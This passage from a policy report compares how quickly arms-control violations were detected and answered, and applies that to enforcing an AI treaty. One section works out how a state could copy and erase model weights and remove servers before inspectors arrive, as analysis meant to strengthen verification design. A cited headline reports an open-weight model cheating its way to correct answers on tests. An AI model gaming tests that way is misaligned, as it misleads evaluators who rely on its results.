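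The radar also seemed less dangerous than the charge implied. The National Photographic Interpretation Center judged from the angle of the radar's antennas that it was meant for early warning, not for guiding interceptors. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a 1986 CIA report that reached the same conclusion and attributed the illegal location to transport and cost. In 1988, twenty senators still insisted that the radar was probably meant to direct a missile defence.

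Soviet officials privately acknowledged in an internal memo of December 1986 that the Americans were right about the treaty violation. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to the radar's construction in October 1987, but a month later his ministers suggested holding out for American concessions. He did not promise to dismantle the radar until September 1989, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation that October. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman finds this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' advice two years earlier. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), as the Soviet Union tried to clear the way for a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

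Almost seven years passed between the detection and demolition of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but enforcement came in time because the radar never operated. A half-built radar was useless to the Soviet Union, and nobody could hide or copy it. A ban on undeclared data centres would have some of the same advantages, since a half-built data centre can't train a model. But companies build data centres in much less than the four years and three months it took to halt work on the radar.

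### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection procedure. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union built a large weapons research organisation called Biopreparat, which it disguised as a civilian enterprise.

The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and at least 68 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the news reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report in October and more details early in 1980. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. They had held some of the evidence for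 months without recognising it. Images of a covert AI data centre could similarly go unnoticed until an informant told analysts where to look.

The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The CIA thought its evidence was circumstantial but "compelling". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the case, told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Other scientists noted that the spores could have come from defensive research, which the convention permits.

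Reagan's finding of January 1984 probably didn't help persuade the doubters. It correctly accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme, but it also included the Yellow Rain charges, which investigators later found unsubstantiated.

Much better evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, shows that this changed little at first. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December and did not mention the programme. The two leaders were also dealing with the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, almost seven months after the defection. In August Shevardnadze told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.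 Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, confirmed the American charges to Bush in February 1992 and issued a decree in April promising to observe the convention. Meselson could finally visit Sverdlovsk that June. In 1994 he published his conclusion that the spores had come from the military site.

If the evidence of early 1980 was credible, detection took about five years and the response took another 12. If nothing before Pasechnik's testimony was good enough, detection took about 14 years and the response another two and a half. The American government found the earlier evidence sufficient, while a well-informed scientist did not.

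It is also unclear whether the response ended the violation. Yeltsin said in May 1992 that some of his experts had tried to keep the truth from him. More than three decades later, the U.S. State Department's compliance report (2025) still has a section on Russia in its biological weapons part.

### North Korea moved faster than the enforcers

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late. In May it declared its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes how inspectors analysed the plutonium and the waste from the process, found that the two did not match, and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. They could not tell whether the undeclared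 amount was grams or kilograms. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste, which North Korea had tried to hide with trees and other camouflage.

The inspectors found the discrepancy within months, partly because North Korea had given them the samples. They then asked to see the two buildings, and North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general demanded a special inspection, the agency's procedure for visiting undeclared sites, and the Board backed him within four days, on 25 February. On 12 March, 15 days later, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

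The Board needed another 20 days to find North Korea in non-compliance, and the Security Council took 40 more to invite it to comply. Both decisions were quick for international bodies, but North Korea had already shifted the dispute from two waste stores to its membership of the treaty. In June it suspended its withdrawal, one day before the notice would have taken effect.

North Korea outpaced the enforcers again in May 1994. Inspectors wanted to study the fuel rods in a working reactor, because the rods' condition and position could show how much plutonium the country had produced. North Korea hurriedly unloaded the rods in a way that made this almost impossible. The Board suspended most technical aid on 10 June, and North Korea quit the agency on 13 June. When the United States proposed sanctions three days later, North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war.

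A visit by former president Jimmy Carter led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop something it should never have started. The deal also postponed inspection of the two waste stores for at least five years, so nobody found out how much plutonium North Korea already had.

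The freeze came too late to stop North Korea from producing the undeclared plutonium, but it did stop the country from producing much more. A larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

The second dispute began in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium supplying the fuel oil decided in November to stop deliveries. This penalty came within weeks, but North Korea used it as a reason to end the freeze. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives the dates that followed:

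- On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze.
- On 22 December it began to cut the agency's seals and disable its cameras.
- On 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave.
- On 11 January 2003 its withdrawal from the treaty took effect, by its own account.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day of notice, because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before it took effect. The other parties never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. An AI treaty could close this loophole by making the full notice period restart after a suspension.

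North Korea went from a monitored nuclear freeze to a claimed withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 30 days. The IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council a month later, and in April 2003 the Council expressed concern. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, 44 months after the Board's report. The Council was evidently able to act within a week, but its members lacked the will to do so until North Korea had tested a weapon.

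### Al Kibar: the strike came before the accusation

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, a site also known as Al Kibar. The accusation came only afterwards. In June 2008 the IAEA's director general told the Board of an allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) cites information that the alleged reactor was not yet operational and contained no nuclear material. If the allegation was right, the strike came before the reactor could produce any plutonium.

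The international procedure took much longer. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008, and Syria then refused to discuss it substantively. Hibbs (2011), for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that a new director general, Yukiya Amano, assessed American intelligence, checked it against public data and agreed with the American conclusion. The agency reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June by 17 votes to six, and that several states questioned the grounds for the finding.

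The finding came three years after the Board first heard the allegation and almost four years after the bombing. It could no longer affect the reactor, but supporters of the finding argued that it protected the credibility of inspections. By destroying the building, Israel had also made it harder for inspectors to prove what had stood there.

### Thirty-seven days in 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. Videos of the victims appeared online the same day. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it was allowed to possess chemical weapons, but it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits their use in war.

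UN inspectors were already in Damascus investigating earlier alleged attacks. On 16 September they confirmed that someone had used sarin, though their mandate did not let them say who. The United States blamed the Syrian government, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. President Barack Obama had prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and five days later Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan. The Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118 on 27 September.

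The attack was so visible that there was almost nothing to detect. The threat of air strikes gave Syria a reason to give up weapons it had not admitted to having a month earlier. Russia wanted to prevent the strikes, so it had a reason to support a resolution instead of vetoing it. The United States and Russia never had to agree on who had fired the rockets, because the plan dealt with the stockpile, not the attack.

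An AI agreement could also postpone the verdict, but the other conditions would be harder to reproduce. In a dispute between the United States and China, neither could threaten air strikes without risking a nuclear war. The 37 days also started with the use of the weapons, many years after Syria had begun to make them. An equivalent AI response would begin when a forbidden model caused a disaster, long after its training had ended.

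Removing the weapons took longer than agreeing to remove them. The last of the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes left Syria in June 2014, ten months after the attack. Experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, later found gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the organisation held the Syrian government responsible. Syria eventually lost some of its rights under the convention (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

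An incomplete declaration would do more damage with a model's weights than it did with Syria's chemical weapons. Even if Syria kept some sarin, it could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes it had surrendered, whereas a state that kept one copy of a model's weights could still use the whole model.

### How long secret facilities stayed hidden

The detection lags for individual facilities vary more than the table suggests. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar within two to four years, but the radar was 30 storeys high and stood in open country. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet Union set up a replacement anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The United States did not learn the plant's full extent until a team visited in 1995, after the Soviet collapse, according to Wampler and Blanton. Iran's undeclared uranium went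 unnoticed for about 12 years, and the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

Satellites worked best when the violation had a distinctive shape. Biopreparat's laboratories could pass for civilian ones, so the best evidence about them came from people who had worked there. A covert data centre would be an intermediate case, because it is large and uses a lot of power but looks much like a lawful one.

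### How far to trust the comparison

Six disputes are too few to calculate a meaningful average, and two of them involve the same country and much the same programme. All six are also famous, and violations that stayed secret can't appear in the table, so true detection lags are probably longer than those listed.

The bias may run the other way for response times. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States and Russia settled disputes over START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, through diplomacy and a joint commission that met in private. Some of those disputes may have ended within weeks, but historians have few records for dating quick, quiet settlements, whereas a dispute that lasts years produces speeches, reports and declassified memos. The typical response may therefore have been faster than these cases suggest, at least when the accused party was willing to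 fix the problem.

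## Treaty texts: how fast inspectors are allowed to arrive

Some arms control treaties give a suspected state only hours of warning before inspectors land, and even the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed at most 24 days of argument over access to a disputed site. The compliance disputes still took years, mostly because governments didn't ask for inspections, states refused them, and councils could not agree on what to do afterwards.

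### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any of its 193 members demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at sites that the other member never declared. The accused state has no right to refuse. The rules are in Article IX, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in Part X of an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. They set out these steps:

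1. The accuser sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), naming the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.
3. The OPCW tells the accused state which site the inspectors will visit, at least 12 hours before they land.
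4. The inspectors and the state negotiate the perimeter, which is the boundary of the area to be inspected. If the state rejects the requested perimeter, it has 24 hours from the landing to propose another, and it must bring the inspectors there within 36 hours of the landing.
5. The two sides can argue at that perimeter for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the state's version becomes final.
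6. The state must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after they landed.
7. The inspectors then have 84 hours, day and night, unless the state agrees to extend the inspection.

The maximum time from notice to the end of the inspection is 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days. The inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, so the facts could be available in about two weeks.

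The Council's vote favours the accuser because members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. Masahiko Asada concludes in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that an inspection would go ahead almost automatically once a state had requested it. The reversed vote in the Iranian snapback worked similarly.

The treaty sets no deadline for inspectors to land, but they must do so in the "minimum time possible". *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through a fictional case in which the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the only two airlines flying to the country had ten free seats each per day. The OPCW also had no separate budget for challenge inspections. Equipment could also be a problem. According to Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical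 Weapons Ban*, the inspectors' main instrument for identifying chemicals weighed 1.5 tonnes with its accessories, although lighter models existed by then.

The accused state could use the waiting time to remove evidence. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, it has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter. Asada calls the state's own record "utterly meaningless" if the state wants to hide something. A violator could therefore have up to 48 hours after the notice to remove evidence before inspectors reach its gates, if the OPCW gave only the minimum notice.

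Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, rules that let the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to a list of known chemicals. It may also have the inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed is not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

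Managed access is a practical way to balance transparency and security. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that one lesson from a series of trial inspections at British government sites was that no building was too sensitive for its owners to offer some access. However, Britain was testing its own readiness and had nothing illegal to hide.

### Deadlines in other agreements

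Other agreements, including the 2015 Iran deal (JCPOA), have similar clauses. The Vienna Document is a set of military transparency rules accepted by 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

| Agreement | Sites | Notice | Access |
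| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any | 12 hours before landing | Within 108 hours of landing |
| INF Treaty, short-notice inspection | Listed missile sites | 16 hours before landing | Within 9 hours of the inspectors naming the site |
| New START | Declared bases and facilities | 32 hours before landing | After the inspectors land and name the site |
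| IAEA Additional Protocol | Declared sites and some other locations | 24 hours, or 2 hours for other places on a site during an inspection there | When the notice ends |
| JCPOA, disputed site | Undeclared | The IAEA first asks for an explanation | Within 24 days of the access request |
| Vienna Document (2011) | A specified area | 36 hours before entry | On entry, for up to 48 hours |
| Test Ban Treaty | An area of up to 1,000 square kilometres | Council decides within 96 hours | Inspectors land within 6 days of the request |

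The JCPOA's 24 days covered three steps. The IAEA and Iran had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a commission of the parties had seven days to advise on a solution, if necessary by a vote of at least five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to carry it out. The United States, the three European governments and the European Union together had five votes, so Russia and China could not block a decision against Iran.

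The shortest deadlines mostly apply to declared sites, where the state has already agreed that inspectors may come and has prepared for them. Getting into an undeclared site takes longer because the two sides first have to settle whether inspectors should be there. For a covert AI project, the relevant deadlines are therefore probably the 108 hours and the 24 days.

Voting rules matter as much as time limits. Under the Test Ban Treaty, an inspection needs votes from at least 30 of the council's 51 members. This means 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining, while 22 abstentions in the OPCW's Council would let it go ahead.

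The INF Treaty also allowed one form of inspection without notice. According to NTI's *INF Treaty*, each side could keep monitors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. About 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk plant for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Because they were already there, they could inspect without anyone first making an accusation.

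### What happened in practice

States have often missed these deadlines or avoided them. In January 2020 the IAEA asked for access to two undeclared locations in Iran under the Additional Protocol, which calls for 24 hours' notice. Iran refused, and inspectors reached the first location only at the end of August and the second in September. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume them before the treaty expired in February 2026.

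In November 2016 the OPCW's Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, Syria. These took place under the Chemical Weapons Convention but were not challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that the OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 to expect inspectors on 29 January. Two days before they were due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The inspectors arrived on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice, and did not see every area.

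The United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah on 14 April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since they evidently knew enough to pick their targets. The OPCW's previous two inspections of Barzah had found no listed chemicals or prohibited activity. A full challenge inspection would have taken slightly longer than the week between the attack and the air strikes, so bombing saved little time. The three governments probably also wanted to punish Syria, which an inspection could not do.

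The OPCW sent a fact-finding team to Douma within five days of the attack. Security problems, including gunfire, explosives and a hostile crowd, kept the team out of the town for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. No treaty deadline can remove such obstacles. The OPCW published its final report in March 2019, almost 11 months after the attack.

The treaties also set no deadline for the most political steps. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can wait as long as it likes before requesting an inspection. After the inspection, the Council has to review the report and "address" whether a violation has occurred, but it has no deadline for reaching a conclusion. Asada traces the vague verb to the United States, which did not want an international body to decide whether there had been a violation.

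Even an inspection that arrived on time would therefore shorten only one part of the response. In the earlier ten-month example, cutting confirmation from three months to two weeks would still leave a response of seven and a half months, more than twice as long as a 90-day training run.

### A right that nobody has used

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1992, some of the people involved expected at least three or four requests a year in the early years, according to Mathews's chapter on the treaty's first review conference. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of a violation at its base in Guantánamo Bay, but neither country had requested a challenge inspection.

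States hold back from requesting inspections partly because they fear a clean result. Inspectors can miss a violation, especially if the accuser doesn't know exactly where to look, and the public may then assume that the accused state is innocent. Asada thinks this worried the United States in particular, because a clean result would make it harder to justify acting alone. A state can always ask for another inspection, as Greengarden points out, but a second request would be harder to defend if the first inspection found nothing.

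Another concern is that the accused state could retaliate by demanding an inspection in return, and the United States would be badly placed to accept one. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives no such right. Greengarden suggests that several states could request an inspection together, so that none of them became the obvious target.

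A request also has to include the information behind the suspicion, which can expose an intelligence source, as in the INF dispute. An easier and less hostile option is to ask the other state for an explanation, which it must give within ten days. Mathews notes that several states have settled concerns through the treaty's clarification procedures.

States disagree about whether they must try those procedures first. China, Iran and Russia have argued that an inspection is a last resort. The European Union answers that the drafters deliberately weakened the text from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". Asada thinks the EU's reading is legally correct, though he sees some merit in the other view.

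Supporters of the system reply that the right to request an inspection deters violations even if nobody uses it. A state planning a secret chemical plant can't rule out an inspection, so it has to spend money on concealment and keep the operation small. If the right deterred every violation, there would be no requests.

This argument is hard to test, but the record counts against its strongest form, since the right to request an inspection did not prevent Syria's incomplete declaration or the sarin attack of 2017. The right also deters less if violators come to believe that nobody will use it. If an inspection had an 80% chance of exposing a violation, but governments requested one in only 5% of cases, inspections would expose only 4% of violations. Britain has therefore argued for using the right regularly, while India objected that entering someone else's house should not become routine.

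In 2000, South Africa proposed a purely technical inspection as a compromise. It would be less political than a challenge inspection but could go further than a routine visit. A similar provision in an AI agreement would let a government request an inspection without starting a public confrontation.

### Ninety-nine mechanisms in 33 treaties

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, makes a broader comparison. It uses the centre's database of arms control agreements, which has 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. It sorts the inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those who work for a new organisation created by the treaty, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

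They report three findings:

- Two-party treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties use inspectors from an organisation in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties.
- All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, are in two-party treaties.
- Organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other.

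The first finding suggests that a US-Chinese agreement would probably start from mutual inspections, while a global one would need its own inspectorate. For a global treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of chips and power use, with site visits as a backup. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because they think states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector.

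The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports an automatic trigger, which would remove the need for an accuser. The explanation about protectors is weaker for that treaty, because Russia alone cannot block an inspection. But it can put pressure on the accuser before the request and block sanctions in the Security Council after the report.

The sample is small. The published percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 two-party mechanisms and 18 of 38 mechanisms in larger treaties, so reclassifying a few cases would noticeably change the "ten times" comparison. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent choices. More importantly, the database records what treaties permit, so it provides little evidence of how quickly anyone acted or whether the inspections caught violators.

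The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at challenge inspections but have not yet published those results, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the papers introducing the database as forthcoming. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), from the same event, scored 31 agreements on six features, which include the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically, but not speed.

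### The same deadlines at a data centre

Suppose a state is training a forbidden model at an undeclared site with 100,000 H100s and learns that inspectors are coming. With eight chips to a server, the site has 12,500 servers. If two people need 40 minutes to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck, 50 pairs working around the clock would clear 75 servers an hour. The table also shows how much of a 90-day training run the state could complete if it kept training during that time instead.

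| Time available | Model and records | Servers removed | Share of a 90-day run completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | Copied elsewhere and erased on site | 900 (7%) | 0.6% |
| 5 days | Same, with time to prepare false records | 9,000 (72%) | 5.6% |
| 24 days | Same, with time to rehearse the staff | All, after 7 days | 27% |

A state with encrypted drives can copy a model elsewhere and make the original unreadable within the first hour. Copying a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and destroying the encryption key takes seconds. Without encryption, the state can overwrite thousands of drives at the same time, so 12 hours should be enough to erase the original.

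The chips are much harder to hide. If inspectors reached the gates 48 hours after the notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, the state would have removed 3,600 servers, and more than 70,000 chips would still be inside. Moving those servers would take 60 truckloads of 60 servers each, which satellites might spot. Under a 24-day rule with nobody watching the gates, the state could empty the site, but it would need somewhere to put 208 truckloads of servers and could not use them until it had reconnected them.

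The state could not remove the building, the cooling plant or the power connection in any of these periods. A site of this size would draw roughly 140 megawatts, and equipment on that scale is slow to dismantle. The electricity company's records would also show months of heavy use, unless the state controlled the company or generated its own power. Five days' notice would therefore be tolerable for a ban on undeclared data centres, and even 24 days would leave strong evidence.

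A ceiling on training compute is different because the building and the chips may be lawful, so inspectors would have to establish what the chips had been doing. Chemical inspectors can accept a five-day delay because many chemical weapons leave traces that survive cleaning. A forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. A chip that has finished one calculation and started another holds no comparable trace of the first. If the state has erased or falsified its records, inspectors may find 100,000 chips running a permitted job and be unable to prove that the chips had ever done anything else.

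Two provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be particularly harmful in an AI treaty. The first, managed access, lets a state cover its computers and log them off, which makes sense at a chemical plant but would hide what AI inspectors came to see. The second bars inspectors from searching people or their private cars as they leave the site, so an employee could carry the model out on a portable drive.

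Shorter notice would help little, since even two hours is enough to copy a model and destroy a key. Inspectors would need records made before the notice and stored where the state could not alter them, perhaps with cameras or permanent monitors like those at Votkinsk. A state would have to accept these measures at its declared data centres in advance. A site that the other parties don't know about would have no monitors or records, and the 12 hours would not begin until somebody found it.

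## Measurement: how long AI training takes and how fast models spread

The 90-day training run in the earlier examples is about as long as the largest disclosed runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models, lists training times for more than 100 models published between 2010 and July 2025. The six that used the most compute took between 89 and 104 days. The table shows four of those six and four smaller models, with average compute per day calculated from the other columns.

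| Model | Developer | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Days | FLOP per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
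| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MegaScale | ByteDance and Peking University | February 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 21 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 3.9 × 10^24 |

Falcon-180B took 180 days to train and MegaScale took 21, though both used almost the same amount of compute. A long run may therefore just mean that the developer had few chips. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time. At Grok 3's average rate, a run would pass 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, after about six hours.

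Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 for large language models that ranked in the top five by compute at release. However, the largest runs in the table stayed at 89 to 100 days from GPT-4 to Grok 3, while compute rose steeply. Either training time has stopped growing for the largest runs, at least for now, or too few runs have been disclosed to tell.

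### Why very long runs may not pay

Epoch AI also argues that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. If it starts early, its chips have more time to work. If it waits, it can buy better chips and use better training methods, but it has less time left to use them. The useful computation it gets is proportional to

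length of run × e^(g × time spent waiting)

where g is the combined rate at which chips and methods improve. The best length for the run is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times a year and that better algorithms have the effect of multiplying compute by three each year. This makes g the sum of the natural logarithms of 1.35 and 3, or about 1.4 per year, and 1/g comes to 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the two rates gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing as before, they will reach the limit in about May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

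The limit is gradual. Under the same formula, a run of six or 12 months gets about 94% of the useful computation of an 8.6-month run. A 24-month run gets 46%, and a three-month run gets 67%. Developers who train for three months presumably accept the loss to release the model sooner.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, written during a mentorship programme in spring 2023, tested an earlier version of this model against 95 past runs. It found little sign that developers balanced the length of a run against the quality of the chips. If they had, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse chips, but this pattern was absent in almost every year. On average, developers used chips that were two and a half years old, which gave them about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available.

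One reason is that new chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. The developer can also keep using its chips after the run, which makes buying them late less wasteful than the model assumes. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they found progress too unpredictable to plan around.

According to the critique, most of Epoch AI's limits are still plausible. Its own limit is roughly six months for runs before 2030, because that was the longest run it found. Epoch AI's later table lists two game-playing systems that trained for longer, 272 and 296 days, so six months is not a firm limit either.

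For enforcement, the minimum length of a training run matters more than the maximum, but neither analysis sets a minimum. According to the critique, inspectors who visit data centres only periodically could miss a fast run. A covert project that can't buy newer chips would gain from waiting only if algorithms improved, and in that case the formula gives a best run length of about 11 months.

### The phases around the main run

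Developers begin with smaller experiments to choose a design and the data. In the main run, called pretraining, they train the model on a huge amount of text and other material. In post-training, they use reinforcement learning and other methods to make the model better at solving problems and following instructions. They then test the model, often let their own staff use it, and release it. These phases can overlap, since staff can test a checkpoint while training continues.

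Public data cover these phases very unevenly. Epoch AI's table gives total training times without separating pretraining from post-training. Even a total may include interruptions. According to the critique, people from EleutherAI said that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training run by changing chips partway through.

One case from 2026 gives a rough idea of how fast post-training can improve a model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the new model has the same pretrained base as the old one and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai may have started the work before June, so it may have taken longer than 59 days.

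The improvement included skills that a treaty might restrict. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). A state could pretrain a model lawfully and then cross a capability limit during post-training, which might leave a few weeks for a response.

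Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 16 October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the restricted release lasted at most nine weeks.

Laboratories disclose little about their 2026 models. Epoch AI's table of training times contains no Anthropic model and no OpenAI model after GPT-4. Another of its tables has compute estimates for two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Internal use is even harder to date, because a company can use a model for months before outsiders know it exists.

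### How quickly one leading model replaces another

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Seven weeks is shorter than any of the six largest disclosed training runs, but this doesn't mean that anyone trains a frontier model from scratch that quickly, because several companies train models at the same time and a company can release several versions of one base model. Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 just missed the lead with 161.0 points, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, although each score was uncertain by several points.

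The index also shows that growth in capability has sped up. The best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The acceleration came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

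METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and roughly every 196 days since 2019. The horizon would become 17 times as long in a year at the fastest of these rates and less than four times as long at the slowest.

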